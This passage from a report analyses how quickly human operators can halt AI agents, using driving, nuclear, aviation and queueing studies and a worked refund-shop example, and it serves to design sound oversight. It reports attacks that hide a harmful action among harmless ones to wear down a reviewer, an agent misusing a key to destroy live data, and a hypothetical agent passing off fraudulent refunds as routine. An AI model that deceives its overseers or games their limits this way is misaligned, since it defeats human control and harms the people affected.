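**Urgency.** People respond more slowly when the situation is less urgent. Zhang et al. found an average takeover time of 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. They explain that drivers with time to spare are able to respond quickly but have less motivation to, so they check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. Rakhshan and colleagues give the example of a driver who is far from a traffic light when it turns yellow and has no reason to brake at once.

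Urgency can also narrow the spread of response times. When the car ahead kept its speed in Peng and colleagues' experiment, drivers took 5.29 seconds on average to gain control after pressing the button, with a standard deviation of 73 percent of the mean. When the car ahead braked hard, they took 2.73 seconds, and the standard deviation fell to 49 percent of the mean.

This could help the refund shop, since operators might speed up on the batches that leave the least time. But while a driver can see an obstacle approaching, an operator can only tell how much time is left before a payout if the screen shows a deadline. Hurrying can also make responses worse. Zhang et al. cite studies in which drivers under time pressure or heavy mental load responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

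**Competing tasks.** In the studies that Zhang et al. compared, holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeovers, while watching or reading something hands-free added 0.29 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers with a newspaper had a longer median takeover time than drivers who monitored the car, and their times varied more.

The evidence on mentally demanding tasks is less clear. Liang et al. conclude that such tasks tend to lengthen takeovers, but Zhang et al. found no significant effect on average takeover time. A driver can perhaps grab the wheel while still thinking about something else, but it is harder for an operator to read a batch of refunds that way.

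**Hesitation before drastic actions.** In the nuclear data, response times varied most for the last-resort systems. Half of the crews' responses came within 1.4 minutes, but the fitted curve implies that one in 20 would take about an hour. That hour is a rough figure because the data come from one drill. Pumping dirty water into a reactor is a drastic step, so some crews may have waited to see whether anything else would work. An operator who has to halt every payout to stop one suspicious batch may also hesitate.

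**Fatigue.** Liang and colleagues distinguish fatigue (exhaustion from heavy work or long passive monitoring) from drowsiness (a strong inclination to sleep). A person can be fatigued without being drowsy, but one often leads to the other. In a handful of studies, drivers who had their eyes closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer to respond than alert drivers with nothing else to do. Zhang et al. couldn't analyse drowsiness more generally because few studies had recorded it.

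**Long quiet periods.** People who watch for rare events tend to lose vigilance, becoming slower to notice them and more likely to miss them. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers were slower to look back at the road after 20 minutes of automated driving than after five, although their takeovers were no worse overall. In another experiment they cite, longer automated driving led to worse takeovers. Neither result is much evidence of how an operator would perform six hours into a night shift.

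Experiments also tend to keep people unusually alert, because researchers issue many takeover requests per session to collect enough data. Eriksson and Stanton issued requests every 30 to 45 seconds, so even the driver who took 25.7 seconds to respond had good reason to expect one. Zhang et al. found that people responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The slower first-takeover times are a better guide to how an operator who receives one genuine alert a month will respond.

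### When nobody responds

A fitted curve leaves out non-responses, just as an average does. With the shop's figures, the curve gives a chance of less than one in a hundred million that a response takes longer than 45 minutes, even though an operator may go to lunch for 45 minutes every day.

Non-response therefore needs its own probability, *q*. The chance that an alert still has no response after a time *t* is:

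*q* + (1 − *q*) × (chance that a response takes longer than *t*)

If the shop's operator never reacts to 2 percent of alerts, the chance of no response within 180 seconds is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7 percent. With ten minutes to respond, almost no responses come too late, but the chance is still just above 2 percent. More time can't bring it below 2 percent. For that, the shop would need a second operator or a system that halts the payout by itself.

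Zhang et al. note that the averages in the takeover studies exclude participants who never reacted. Some responses are also incomplete. Gruden and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. A log that counts any input as a response would record these drivers as successes.

The opposite mistake is to count every missing response as a non-response. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* reports a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Drivers took over before the end of the trial in 85.6 percent of the trials analysed. In some of the remaining trials, the driver might have taken over a few seconds later, particularly when the failure was mild and the car was still far from the edge of the lane. Statisticians call these response times censored, meaning that they are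 known only to be longer than the trial. The shop faces the same problem when a payout goes through after 150 seconds and the alert disappears from the screen. It should record "longer than 150 seconds" and keep the alert open long enough to find out whether the operator would ever have answered.

### What carries over to AI agents

Response times probably also have a long right tail among people who oversee AI agents, since this pattern appears both in cars and in nuclear control rooms. Non-responses still need to be counted separately. Most effects are likely to have the same direction too, so operators will probably respond faster with practice, fewer distractions and a clear sense of how urgent the alert is.

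The sizes of these effects are less likely to carry over. A handheld device slows drivers largely because they have to put it down and move their arms to the wheel, whereas the shop's operator already has a hand on the mouse. The figure of 2.72 seconds is even less useful, because drivers can see the obstacle and know from years of experience what it means, but an operator has to work out what an agent has done and why it matters. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a key that the company had created for managing internet domains. Wang and colleagues report in their study of agent failures that the key could also be used to destroy live data, which was not apparent from its purpose. An operator could have read the agent's command within three seconds without understanding the danger.

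Nuclear crews who had to diagnose a fault are a better comparison, but an imperfect one. They worked in teams, with written procedures and years of training on a single plant. Someone who oversees an agent may work alone on tasks that change every week, which would make the nuclear times optimistic. But a modern screen could gather the evidence faster than a 1980s control room.

The nuclear data suggest that a designer without records would be safer assuming a wider spread than the driving data show. Six of the ten nuclear groups have a σ between about 0.9 and 1.2, roughly twice the 0.48 that the takeover studies imply. If the shop assumed a median of 60 seconds and a σ of 1, its 95th percentile would be 311 seconds instead of 180. The shop could narrow the assumed spread after timing its own operators.

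These times don't measure whether the operator made the right decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat the ability to intervene as depending on authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation.

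## Calculating the chance that a stop comes in time

A designer calculates the probability that a stop comes too late by comparing the distribution of the time required, R, with the distribution of the time available, A. The result depends on how far apart the two medians are and how widely each time varies around its median.

### From two curves to one number

Suppose a quarter of the refund shop's bad batches give the operator 90 seconds to stop them, half give 180 and the other quarter give 360. The operator's response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 60 seconds and a spread, σR, of 0.8. The operator is always free and a halt takes effect at once, so the time required equals the response time.

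| Time available | Share of bad batches | Chance that the operator takes longer | Late halts, as a share of all bad batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 25 percent | 30.6 percent | 7.7 percent |
| 180 seconds | 50 percent | 8.5 percent | 4.2 percent |
| 360 seconds | 25 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.3 percent |

The probability that a halt comes too late is the sum of the last column, 12.2 percent. More than 60 percent of the late halts come from the quarter of batches that leave the least time.

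In practice the time available can take any value, and the sum becomes an integral:

P(late) = P(R > A) = ∫ *g*(*t*) × [1 − *F*(*t*)] d*t*

Here *g*(*t*) is the probability density of the time available, *F*(*t*) is the chance that the operator has finished by time *t*, and *t* runs from zero to infinity. The integral works for curves of any shape if the two times are independent. A designer can instead draw a random value from each curve many thousands of times and count how often R is larger.

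If both times are lognormal, there is a shortcut. The operator is in time when ln A − ln R is greater than zero. Each logarithm follows a bell curve, and the difference between two independent bell curves is another bell curve. Its middle is ln(median A) − ln(median R), and its variance is the sum of the two variances. Therefore:

P(in time) = Φ[(ln median A − ln median R) / √(σA² + σR²)]

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. Because a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, only the ratio of the medians matters. An operator with a median response time of one hour and three hours available has the same chance of stopping the AI in time as an operator with a median of 60 seconds and 180 seconds available.

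### The refund shop's result

At the shop, the median time available is 180 seconds and the median response time is 60 seconds. A σR of 0.8 is slightly larger than the 0.67 from the shop's own records and smaller than in most of the nuclear data. A σA of 0.5 means that 5 percent of bad batches leave less than 79 seconds and 5 percent leave more than 410 seconds. This range is wider than the timing of the monitor's checks alone would produce, because the payment company's speed also varies.

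The formula gives ln(3) ÷ √(0.25 + 0.64), or 1.16, and Φ(1.16) is about 0.88, so the stop has about an 88 percent chance of coming in time. About one bad batch in eight pays out before the stop, even though the mean response time is 83 seconds and the mean time available is 204 seconds.

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time. The last column multiplies each result by 0.95, on the assumption that the operator never reacts to 5 percent of alerts.

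| Change | In time, if the operator responds | In time, with 5 percent non-response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 percent | 83.4 percent |
| Median response of 30 seconds instead of 60 | 97.1 percent | 92.3 percent |
| σR of 0.4 instead of 0.8 | 95.7 percent | 90.9 percent |
| σA of 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 90.5 percent | 86.0 percent |
| Median time available of 540 seconds instead of 180 | 99.0 percent | 94.1 percent |

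Making the operator more consistent helps almost as much as making the operator twice as fast. Making the time available more consistent helps less, because the operator contributes most of the variation. But consistency only helps if the median response time is shorter than the median time available. If the median time available were 40 seconds, halving σR would lower the chance of a timely stop from 33 percent to 26 percent, because unusually fast responses would be rarer.

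To reach 99 percent, the median time available has to be nine times the median response time. The shop could reach that ratio with a median response time of 20 seconds, which seems unrealistic for someone who has to read a batch, or with the ten-minute hold described earlier, which gives a median time available of 540 seconds. The hold might do better than the table suggests, because if only the timing of the checks varied, the operator would have between 480 and 600 seconds for every batch and would respond in time for 99.7 percent of them.

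None of these changes can raise the last column above 95 percent.

### The nuclear formula behind it

The Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for the power industry, developed an earlier version of this calculation from simulator experiments with control-room crews. It goes by the name HCR/ORE, for "human cognitive reliability" and "operator reliability experiments". Dawson (2007), in *Evaluation of Human Error Probabilities for Post-Initiating Events*, gives the formula:

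P(late) = 1 − Φ[ln(Tw ÷ T½) ÷ σ]

T½ is the median time that crews take to start the correct action, and σ is the spread of those times. Tw is the time they have to diagnose the problem and start the action. The analyst finds Tw by subtracting the time needed to carry out the action from the time between the first cue and irreversible damage. The shop can subtract a lag in its payment system in the same way. With exactly 180 seconds available, the operator would be late for 8.5 percent of batches. If a halt took 30 seconds to take effect, only 150 seconds would remain for the response, and this would rise to 12.6 percent.

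HCR/ORE uses a single figure for the time available, which is the same as setting σA to zero. The NRC warns that this understates the late probability. In its example, the time operators need has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times are lognormal, the late probability is 0.0029. If the time available is always 30 minutes, the late probability is 0.00013, about 1/22 as high.

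A single time limit can also make the estimate too pessimistic. *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis* (Suh, Kim and Park, 2021) examines a severe accident in which staff have to bring in portable pumps before the reactor vessel fails. With one fixed time limit, the probability of being too late was 0.96 or higher in every case. But in the simulations, the chance of vessel failure rose gradually, from about 5 percent if pumping started after 30 minutes to certainty after 300. Using this whole range lowered the probability of being too late to between 0.12 and 0.53. A fixed limit can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on where in the range the analyst sets it.

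The probability of a late stop also depends on the shape of the curve. In the NRC's example, replacing the lognormal curve for the time available with a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for times to failure, raises that probability from 0.0029 to 0.025. Both curves have the same median and 95th percentile, but the Weibull makes short times more likely. The shop should therefore measure the 5th percentile of its time available, because the operator is most likely to lose the batches with the least time, and the median and 95th percentile indicate little about those.

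Estimates of σ for nuclear crews vary widely. The NRC suggests 0.28 for actions in the control room and cautions that this may be too optimistic elsewhere. Suh and colleagues quote HCR/ORE averages of 0.57 for responses to an alarm, 0.38 for actions that crews take once a measurement passes a set level, and 0.77 for actions that they must take before a measurement reaches a critical value. The last type is closest to halting a payout before it becomes final. In the shop, 97 percent of halts would come in time with a σR of 0.28, and 80 percent with a σR of 1.2, which is within the range that Weston and colleagues found. A designer who borrows σ from another field should run the calculation with a low value and a high one.

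Dawson also says the formula is wrong at long times, where it predicts that almost nobody fails. The experiments behind the curve left out crews that had misdiagnosed the situation, and more time doesn't necessarily help a crew that is confidently doing the wrong thing, so the real failure rate levels off at some minimum. Dawson advises analysts not to extend the curve beyond the times that crews have recorded. He generally recommends making a second estimate from the possible causes of failure and using whichever reasonable figure is higher.

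That second method covers eight causes of failure, such as a skipped step in a procedure or a misread display. Another is misleading information. If the displayed information matches what the procedure describes, the method treats this risk as negligible. If it doesn't match, and operators have no warning or training that would help them see the problem, the method sets the chance of failure at 100 percent. An agent that describes thirty fraudulent refunds as a routine product recall could put the shop's operator in this position, however long the payout takes.

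### Adding the chance of a wrong decision

The NRC's method, known as IDHEAS-ECA, combines the probability of running out of time, Pt, with the probability of failing despite having enough time, Pc. The chance that the action fails is:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

The operator has to respond in time and judge correctly, so the chances of success multiply. Suppose the shop's operator misjudges one bad batch in ten. The chance of stopping a bad batch is then 0.878 (being in time) × 0.95 (responding at all) × 0.90 (judging correctly), or about 75 percent. The NRC counts a missed cue as a detection failure within Pc, so a designer who enters non-responses separately, as here, has to leave them out of Pc to avoid counting them twice.

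To estimate Pc, the analyst divides the action into its critical tasks and identifies how each could fail. Each kind of failure gets a base probability that depends on how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and how available and reliable the information is. The analyst then gives a weight to each other problem that makes failure more likely, such as a poor screen or frequent interruptions. To combine the weights, the analyst adds up the amount by which each exceeds one, then multiplies the base probability by one plus that total. With a base probability of 1 percent and two problems weighted 2 and 3, the result is 1 percent × (1 + 1 + 2), or 4 percent. The lowest base probabilities are for a supervised team whose members check each other's work, so they are probably too low for someone who works alone.

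Analysts can also give credit for mistakes that people notice and correct, but the NRC requires a way to undo the mistake, a cue that reveals it, someone responsible for watching for the cue, and enough time left to act on it. An operator who marks a bad batch as safe might meet these conditions while the shop still holds the money, but not if marking the batch releases the payment, because the mistake can't then be undone.

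Hurrying an operator can lower Pt but raise Pc. The NRC calculates Pt for people working at a normal pace and counts the effects of time pressure in Pc. Suppose a manager tells the shop's operator to hurry, and the median response falls from 60 seconds to 30 while misjudgements rise from 10 percent to 20. A larger share of halts then comes in time, but the chance of stopping a bad batch falls slightly, from 75 percent to 74. A better screen could also reduce the median response to 30 seconds, without the extra mistakes.

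### Alerting earlier

The shop can also gain time by alerting sooner. Most monitors give each step or batch a risk score and raise an alert when the score crosses a threshold. A lower threshold lets the alert come earlier, but more harmless batches will cross it too.

The formula helps to estimate whether earlier alerts are worth the extra false alarms. Suppose that halting a bad batch in time saves $1,500 and that one batch in 200 is bad. Lowering the alert threshold raises the median time available from 180 seconds to 240, but it also raises the share of harmless batches that trigger an alert from 5 percent to 10. With 5 percent non-response, the share of timely halts rises from 83.4 percent to 88.3. That saves about $73 per bad batch, before counting misjudgements, but adds ten false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if each false alarm costs less than about $7 in staff time and delayed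 refunds. A second minute saves only another $38, so if it also adds ten false alarms, each must cost less than $4. If operators start to distrust the alerts, their median response time may also rise and cancel some of the gain.

Monitors for AI agents involve the same tradeoff. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict, from an agent's steps so far, whether its run would fail. They set the threshold so that about 10 percent of successful runs would trigger an alert. On four sets of tasks, the monitor caught 56 to 93 percent of failing runs. In one failed run of 20 steps, the alert came at step 13.

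Two simpler monitors caught at least 81 percent of the failures on three of the four sets, but their alerts arrived just before the run ended. A designer who looked only at the share of failures caught might choose one of these and leave the operator with almost no time. When Huang and colleagues had their monitor predict more steps ahead, its alerts always came earlier, but on some tasks it missed more failures. These were failures to complete a task, not harmful acts, so the percentages may not apply to a monitor that looks for harm.

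Evidence of a failure may come late. *When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three language models rated every turn in failed conversations and agent runs for its relevance to the failure. Only 5 to 11 percent of turns were highly relevant, and the first came, on average, 59 to 84 percent of the way through. The models rated the turns in hindsight, so a live monitor might recognise the problem even later. Lowering the alert threshold before there is any real evidence mostly adds false alarms. Baidya and colleagues built a monitor with a single setting that adjusts the balance between accuracy and earliness, so an operator can ask for earlier alerts during a risky period without retraining it.

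Some alerts come early only by chance. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) separates alarms that come before a language model's failure begins from those that come after, and compares each monitor with one that raises alarms at random under the same false-alarm budget. Some random alarms can happen to fall before a failure, so a monitor must produce early alarms at a higher rate than the random one to show that it can predict failures.

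### How aircraft designers planned for slow pilots

All large passenger aircraft carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. It can't fly the aircraft, so its value depends on how soon the pilots respond. The TCAS logic assumes that they start to respond after five seconds.

*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) presents alerting logic for pilots whose response delay is random. In its model, a pilot who has not yet responded to the first instruction has a one-in-six chance of responding in each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. The model assigns a penalty of 1 to a near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and a penalty of 0.01 to an alert. An alert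 is therefore worth giving if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point.

A computer worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the choice with the lowest expected cost in every situation. Nineteen seconds into one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for an instruction to descend, 0.055 for an instruction to climb and 0.046 for no instruction yet, so the system told the pilot to descend. TCAS gave the same instruction six seconds later, too late to prevent a near-collision.

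Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer then ran half a million simulated encounters.

| Alerting logic | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, fixed pilot delay | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, random pilot delay | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for a fixed delay | 0.58 | 1.40 | 11.5 percent |
| Optimised for a random delay | 0.59 | 0.72 | 12.9 percent |
| TCAS | 1.13 | 2.69 | 47.5 percent |

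Planning for a random delay roughly halved the near-collisions when the delay was random and made almost no difference when it was fixed. It also slightly increased the number of alerts. For the shop, this suggests basing the alert threshold on the whole response-time curve, even if the operator turns out to be more consistent than expected.

The result depends on the simulation being realistic, a concern that *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raises about this whole approach. The pilot model looks optimistic, because it implies that only about 5 percent of pilots would still not have responded after 15 seconds. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2018) used radar recordings of real encounters and found that pilots complied within 15 seconds only about 56 percent of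 the time. Many of the others probably had good reason not to comply, such as seeing that the other aircraft was safely clear. Even so, a designer who assumed 5 percent non-response would greatly overestimate how often people follow the system's instructions.

### When the two times are linked

The shop's formula assumes that the operator is no slower on urgent batches than on others. Londner and Moss tested a similar assumption. They simulated almost four million encounters, first giving every pilot a 66 percent chance of complying, then using a chance that varied by encounter but still averaged 66 percent. The estimated collision risk was higher in the second case, by 21 percent when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11 percent when only one did, because pilots were less likely to comply in the encounters where complying mattered most.

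Part of this link may be an artefact. Some of the radar recordings came from routine situations, such as parallel departures, in which pilots could safely ignore the instruction, while the matching simulated encounters were dangerous. But wherever a link does exist, an average response rate is too optimistic if people respond less when a response matters more, and too pessimistic if they respond more.

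For lognormal times, the shop can account for this link by changing the formula's denominator to √(σA² + σR² − 2ρσAσR), where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of the two times. If the operator speeds up on urgent batches, as drivers tend to, ρ is positive. A ρ of 0.5 raises the share of halts that come in time from 88 to 94 percent. If the fastest frauds are also the hardest to understand, ρ is negative, and a ρ of −0.5 lowers the share to 83 percent. The shop can estimate ρ if it logs both times for each alert.

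The outcomes of alerts can also depend on one another. If each of ten bad batches has an 83.4 percent chance of a timely halt and the outcomes are independent, the shop stops all ten only 16 percent of the time. But failures will probably cluster. An operator who is at lunch misses every batch in that hour, and while an operator handles one alert, the next has to wait. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models AI incidents that trigger further incidents, which would make such clusters more common. The average number of missed batches may be no higher than under independence, but the losses happen close together, and a business that could absorb one bad batch a week might not survive five in an hour.

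### When operators differ

The formula also shows that pooling response times can hide a large difference between operators. Suppose two operators each take half of the shop's alerts, with median response times of 40 and 90 seconds. If each has a σ of 0.69, their pooled times have a median of 60 seconds and a σ of about 0.8, the same figures as before. The shop still stops about 88 percent of bad batches in time, but the faster operator stops 96 percent and the slower one 79 percent.

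A lognormal curve may not fit if the operators fall into two distinct groups, such as people at their desks and people on call at home. For such cases, the NRC lets analysts enter the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles directly and calculate the integral from them.

The curve also changes with conditions. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* recommends starting with a curve for the ordinary variation between crews and then adjusting it for known influences on performance. The shop could, for example, make separate estimates for the day and night shifts. If the median response rises from 60 seconds to 90 at night and nothing else changes, the share of timely halts falls from 88 percent to 77. This calculation does not account for operators who have fallen asleep.

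## When one operator watches many AI agents

The chance of a timely stop was 88 percent when the refund shop's operator was always free. An operator who watches many agents may still be handling one alert when the next arrives, and the wait adds to the time required.

Halting a batch takes the operator a median of 60 seconds, but someone then has to check all thirty refunds, release the legitimate ones and record the decision. If each alert occupies an operator for four minutes on average, and the shop's agents together raise 20 alerts an hour, that makes 80 minutes of work an hour, and one operator would fall further and further behind. Two operators could keep up, with 120 minutes an hour between them, but alerts would still wait 3.2 minutes on average.

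### The queue model

This figure comes from a standard queue model that Besanson uses in SARC to relate alerting rules to staffing needs. Alerts arrive randomly and independently at an average rate λ. Each of *c* operators handles alerts at an average rate μ, and handling times are exponentially distributed, so most are short and a few are long. Here λ is 20 an hour, and μ is 15 an hour because an alert takes four minutes on average.

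Two quantities describe how busy the operators are. The load, *a* = λ ÷ μ, is the average number of operators the work would occupy, and the utilisation, ρ = *a* ÷ *c*, is the share of their time that it fills. The chance that an alert finds everyone busy is known as the Erlang-C probability:

P(wait) = *B* ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *B*), where *B* = (*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) ÷ (1 − ρ)

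The mean wait, counting alerts that don't wait at all, is:

Mean wait = P(wait) ÷ (*c*μ − λ)

With two operators, *a* is 1.33, ρ is 0.67 and *B* is 2.67. The chance of waiting is 2.67 ÷ 5, or 53 percent, and the mean wait is 0.53 ÷ (30 − 20) hours, or 3.2 minutes.

If operators take alerts in order of arrival, the share of alerts that wait longer than time *t* is P(wait) × *e*^(−(*c*μ − λ)*t*). Besanson does not give this formula, but it follows from the same model.

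| Alerts an hour | Operators | Time occupied | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 67 percent | 3.2 minutes | 32 percent |
| 20 | 3 | 44 percent | 26 seconds | 5 percent |
| 27 | 2 | 90 percent | 17 minutes | 73 percent |
| 27 | 3 | 60 percent | 71 seconds | 14 percent |

Adding a third operator cuts the mean wait by more than 85 percent. With two operators, a 35 percent increase in alerts makes the mean wait five times as long. Waits grow this steeply because busy operators have little spare time to clear a backlog that builds up over a quarter of an hour, and they can't use earlier idle time to handle alerts that haven't arrived yet.

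The rate λ has to include alerts from all the agents. Besanson defines it per agent, so a designer who uses that figure directly would leave out most of the alerts. If each of the shop's agents raises one alert every two hours, 20 alerts an hour come from 40 agents. A manager might add 14 more agents in an afternoon, which would raise the rate to 27 alerts an hour.

### What the mean wait hides

Besanson considers a human check too slow when the mean wait exceeds the reversibility window. The shop's window, the time between approving a refund and paying it out, is typically 240 seconds. With two operators the mean wait is 192 seconds, so the shop's check would be fast enough by this standard.

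Alerts should not be batched this way, because about 27 percent of them would wait longer than 240 seconds before anyone looked at them. Some of the others could also be handled too late, since the monitor has already used part of the response window and the operator still has to read the batch and decide.

A better test adds a random wait to the random response time and compares the sum with the time available. Using the same response times and times available as before, and assuming that the operator does respond, the results are:

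| Operators | Halts that come in time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56 percent |
| 3 | 81 percent |
| 4 | 86 percent |
| Always one free | 88 percent |

An arrangement that passes Besanson's test would therefore miss 44 percent of bad batches. (SARC does require that an unanswered request be denied, which limits the harm when its test is too generous.)

Even these figures may be optimistic, because the model assumes a moderate spread of handling times. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows that, for a single review team, the mean wait is proportional to (1 + *v*²) ÷ 2, where *v* is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their mean. For exponential times, *v* and this factor are both 1. If the shop's handling times were lognormal with a σ of 1.2, which is within the range for nuclear crews, the factor would be 2.1. As an approximation for two operators, this would raise the mean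 wait from 3.2 minutes to nearly seven, with the same average handling time.

Bartolucci and Vivo expect AI to widen the spread because people check most AI output quickly, but the errors they miss lead to long repair jobs for the same team later. In the shop, an operator who wrongly clears a batch may spend an hour dealing with the consequences while new alerts wait.

### When many agents fail together

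AI agents often run on the same model, use the same tools and receive the same updates, so one fault can make many of them raise alerts at once. Their alerts are therefore less likely to arrive randomly and independently than calls to a call centre from customers with unrelated problems.

Suppose a faulty update makes the shop's agents raise their 20 alerts within a few seconds instead of over an hour. If each alert takes an operator exactly four minutes, two operators start on two alerts immediately and two more every four minutes, reaching the last two after 36 minutes. The mean wait is 18 minutes. A third operator would reduce this to about 11 minutes, but only one more alert would be started within the first three minutes. The hourly average is still 20 alerts, so a staffing plan based on it would not reveal these delays.

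Bursts also remove much of the advantage of a large team. When alerts are independent, the number of spare operators, beyond those the load would occupy, needs to grow only with the square root of the load. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces this queueing theory rule to work by Halfin and Whitt in 1981. If the shop had 200 independent alerts an hour and 16 operators, 5 percent of the alerts would wait more than three minutes. Ten separate teams handling the same alerts would need three operators each, or 30 in total. The large team needs fewer operators because some agents are quiet while others are busy, but a shared fault makes them all busy at once.

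Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied staffing for this kind of arrival. In their model, a driverless car that needs help sends a remote centre a batch of tasks, because software simulates several possible futures and people must judge each one. Their method increases the number of operators in proportion to batch size. They still found remote centres far more efficient than a safety driver in every car, since most cars need no help most of the time. The shop can draw the same conclusion about shared operators, provided it plans for its largest plausible burst as well as its average hour.

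### The Waymo backlog

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a human remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic lights were out by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog, even though the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

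Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. Some cars stopped more than once, a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, so some local accounts were mistaken in reporting more than 1,500 stalled cars. The stop count overstates the backlog's direct effect because it includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers. Waiting cars may have caused some of that traffic. If so, slow answers helped cause more stops, and a queue that grows this way takes longer to clear than the model predicts.

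According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer requests and don't watch cars continuously. One assistant for 43 cars can work well when the cars need help at different times. But if all 829 cars had asked at the same moment, each of the 70 assistants would have had about 12 requests, and no assistants would have been free for other cities. Nobody outside the company can calculate the actual waits, because Waymo hasn't disclosed how often its remote staff step in. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to provide that figure.

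The same event also overloaded a second queue, Waymo's hotline for first responders. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing that city emergency staff called the hotline 31 times and that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. A state law capped the wait to reach a person on such lines at 30 seconds, starting in July 2026. The hearing also covered an ambulance that a Waymo car had delayed for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026).

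Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedies partly support his view. The company set up internal alerts for a sudden rise in requests, so that managers can act sooner. It can also notify every car in a region of a blackout. A Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars with this information don't need to send requests at dark traffic lights. This prevents the surge in requests, but it also removes a human check in the conditions for which Waymo had added it.

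Waymo's cars stayed put until someone answered, but an operator on the loop with the same backlog would lose control of most of the actions in it.

### Operators who stop looking closely

In the queue model, the operator gives the fiftieth alert as much care as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead simulates a reviewer who tires. A monitor scored 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them hard to judge, and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent.

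| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 percent | 56 percent | 69 percent |
| 25 | 64 percent | 42 percent | 57 percent |
| 50 | 72 percent | 22 percent | 39 percent |

In every case, sending the reviewer everything was less safe than sending about two thirds. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among harmless ones. When the monitor sent 88 percent of routine actions to a reviewer who tired after 25, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time with only 50 harmless actions. When the monitor sent 26 percent, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

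These are simulations with no human reviewers. The result follows largely from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and the simulated reviewer never recovers during a break. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many alerts a real operator can handle. The simulations do show that a designer can't assume extra alerts are harmless just because a person will see them.

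A long queue can lead even a rested reviewer to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's mathematical model, each minute of checking delays more work when the queue is long, so the reviewer does best by letting more low-risk and medium-risk output through unchecked and spending less time on the rest. The shop's operators might do the same at 27 alerts an hour. Their handling times would fall and the queue would appear to improve, but more bad batches would get through.

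*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real projects, in which 400 people repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews. Over roughly the same months, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approval, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. The median time from proposal to review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they attribute mainly to longer queues.

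Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Others stopped reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the actions had automatic approval. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

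### What the shop can change

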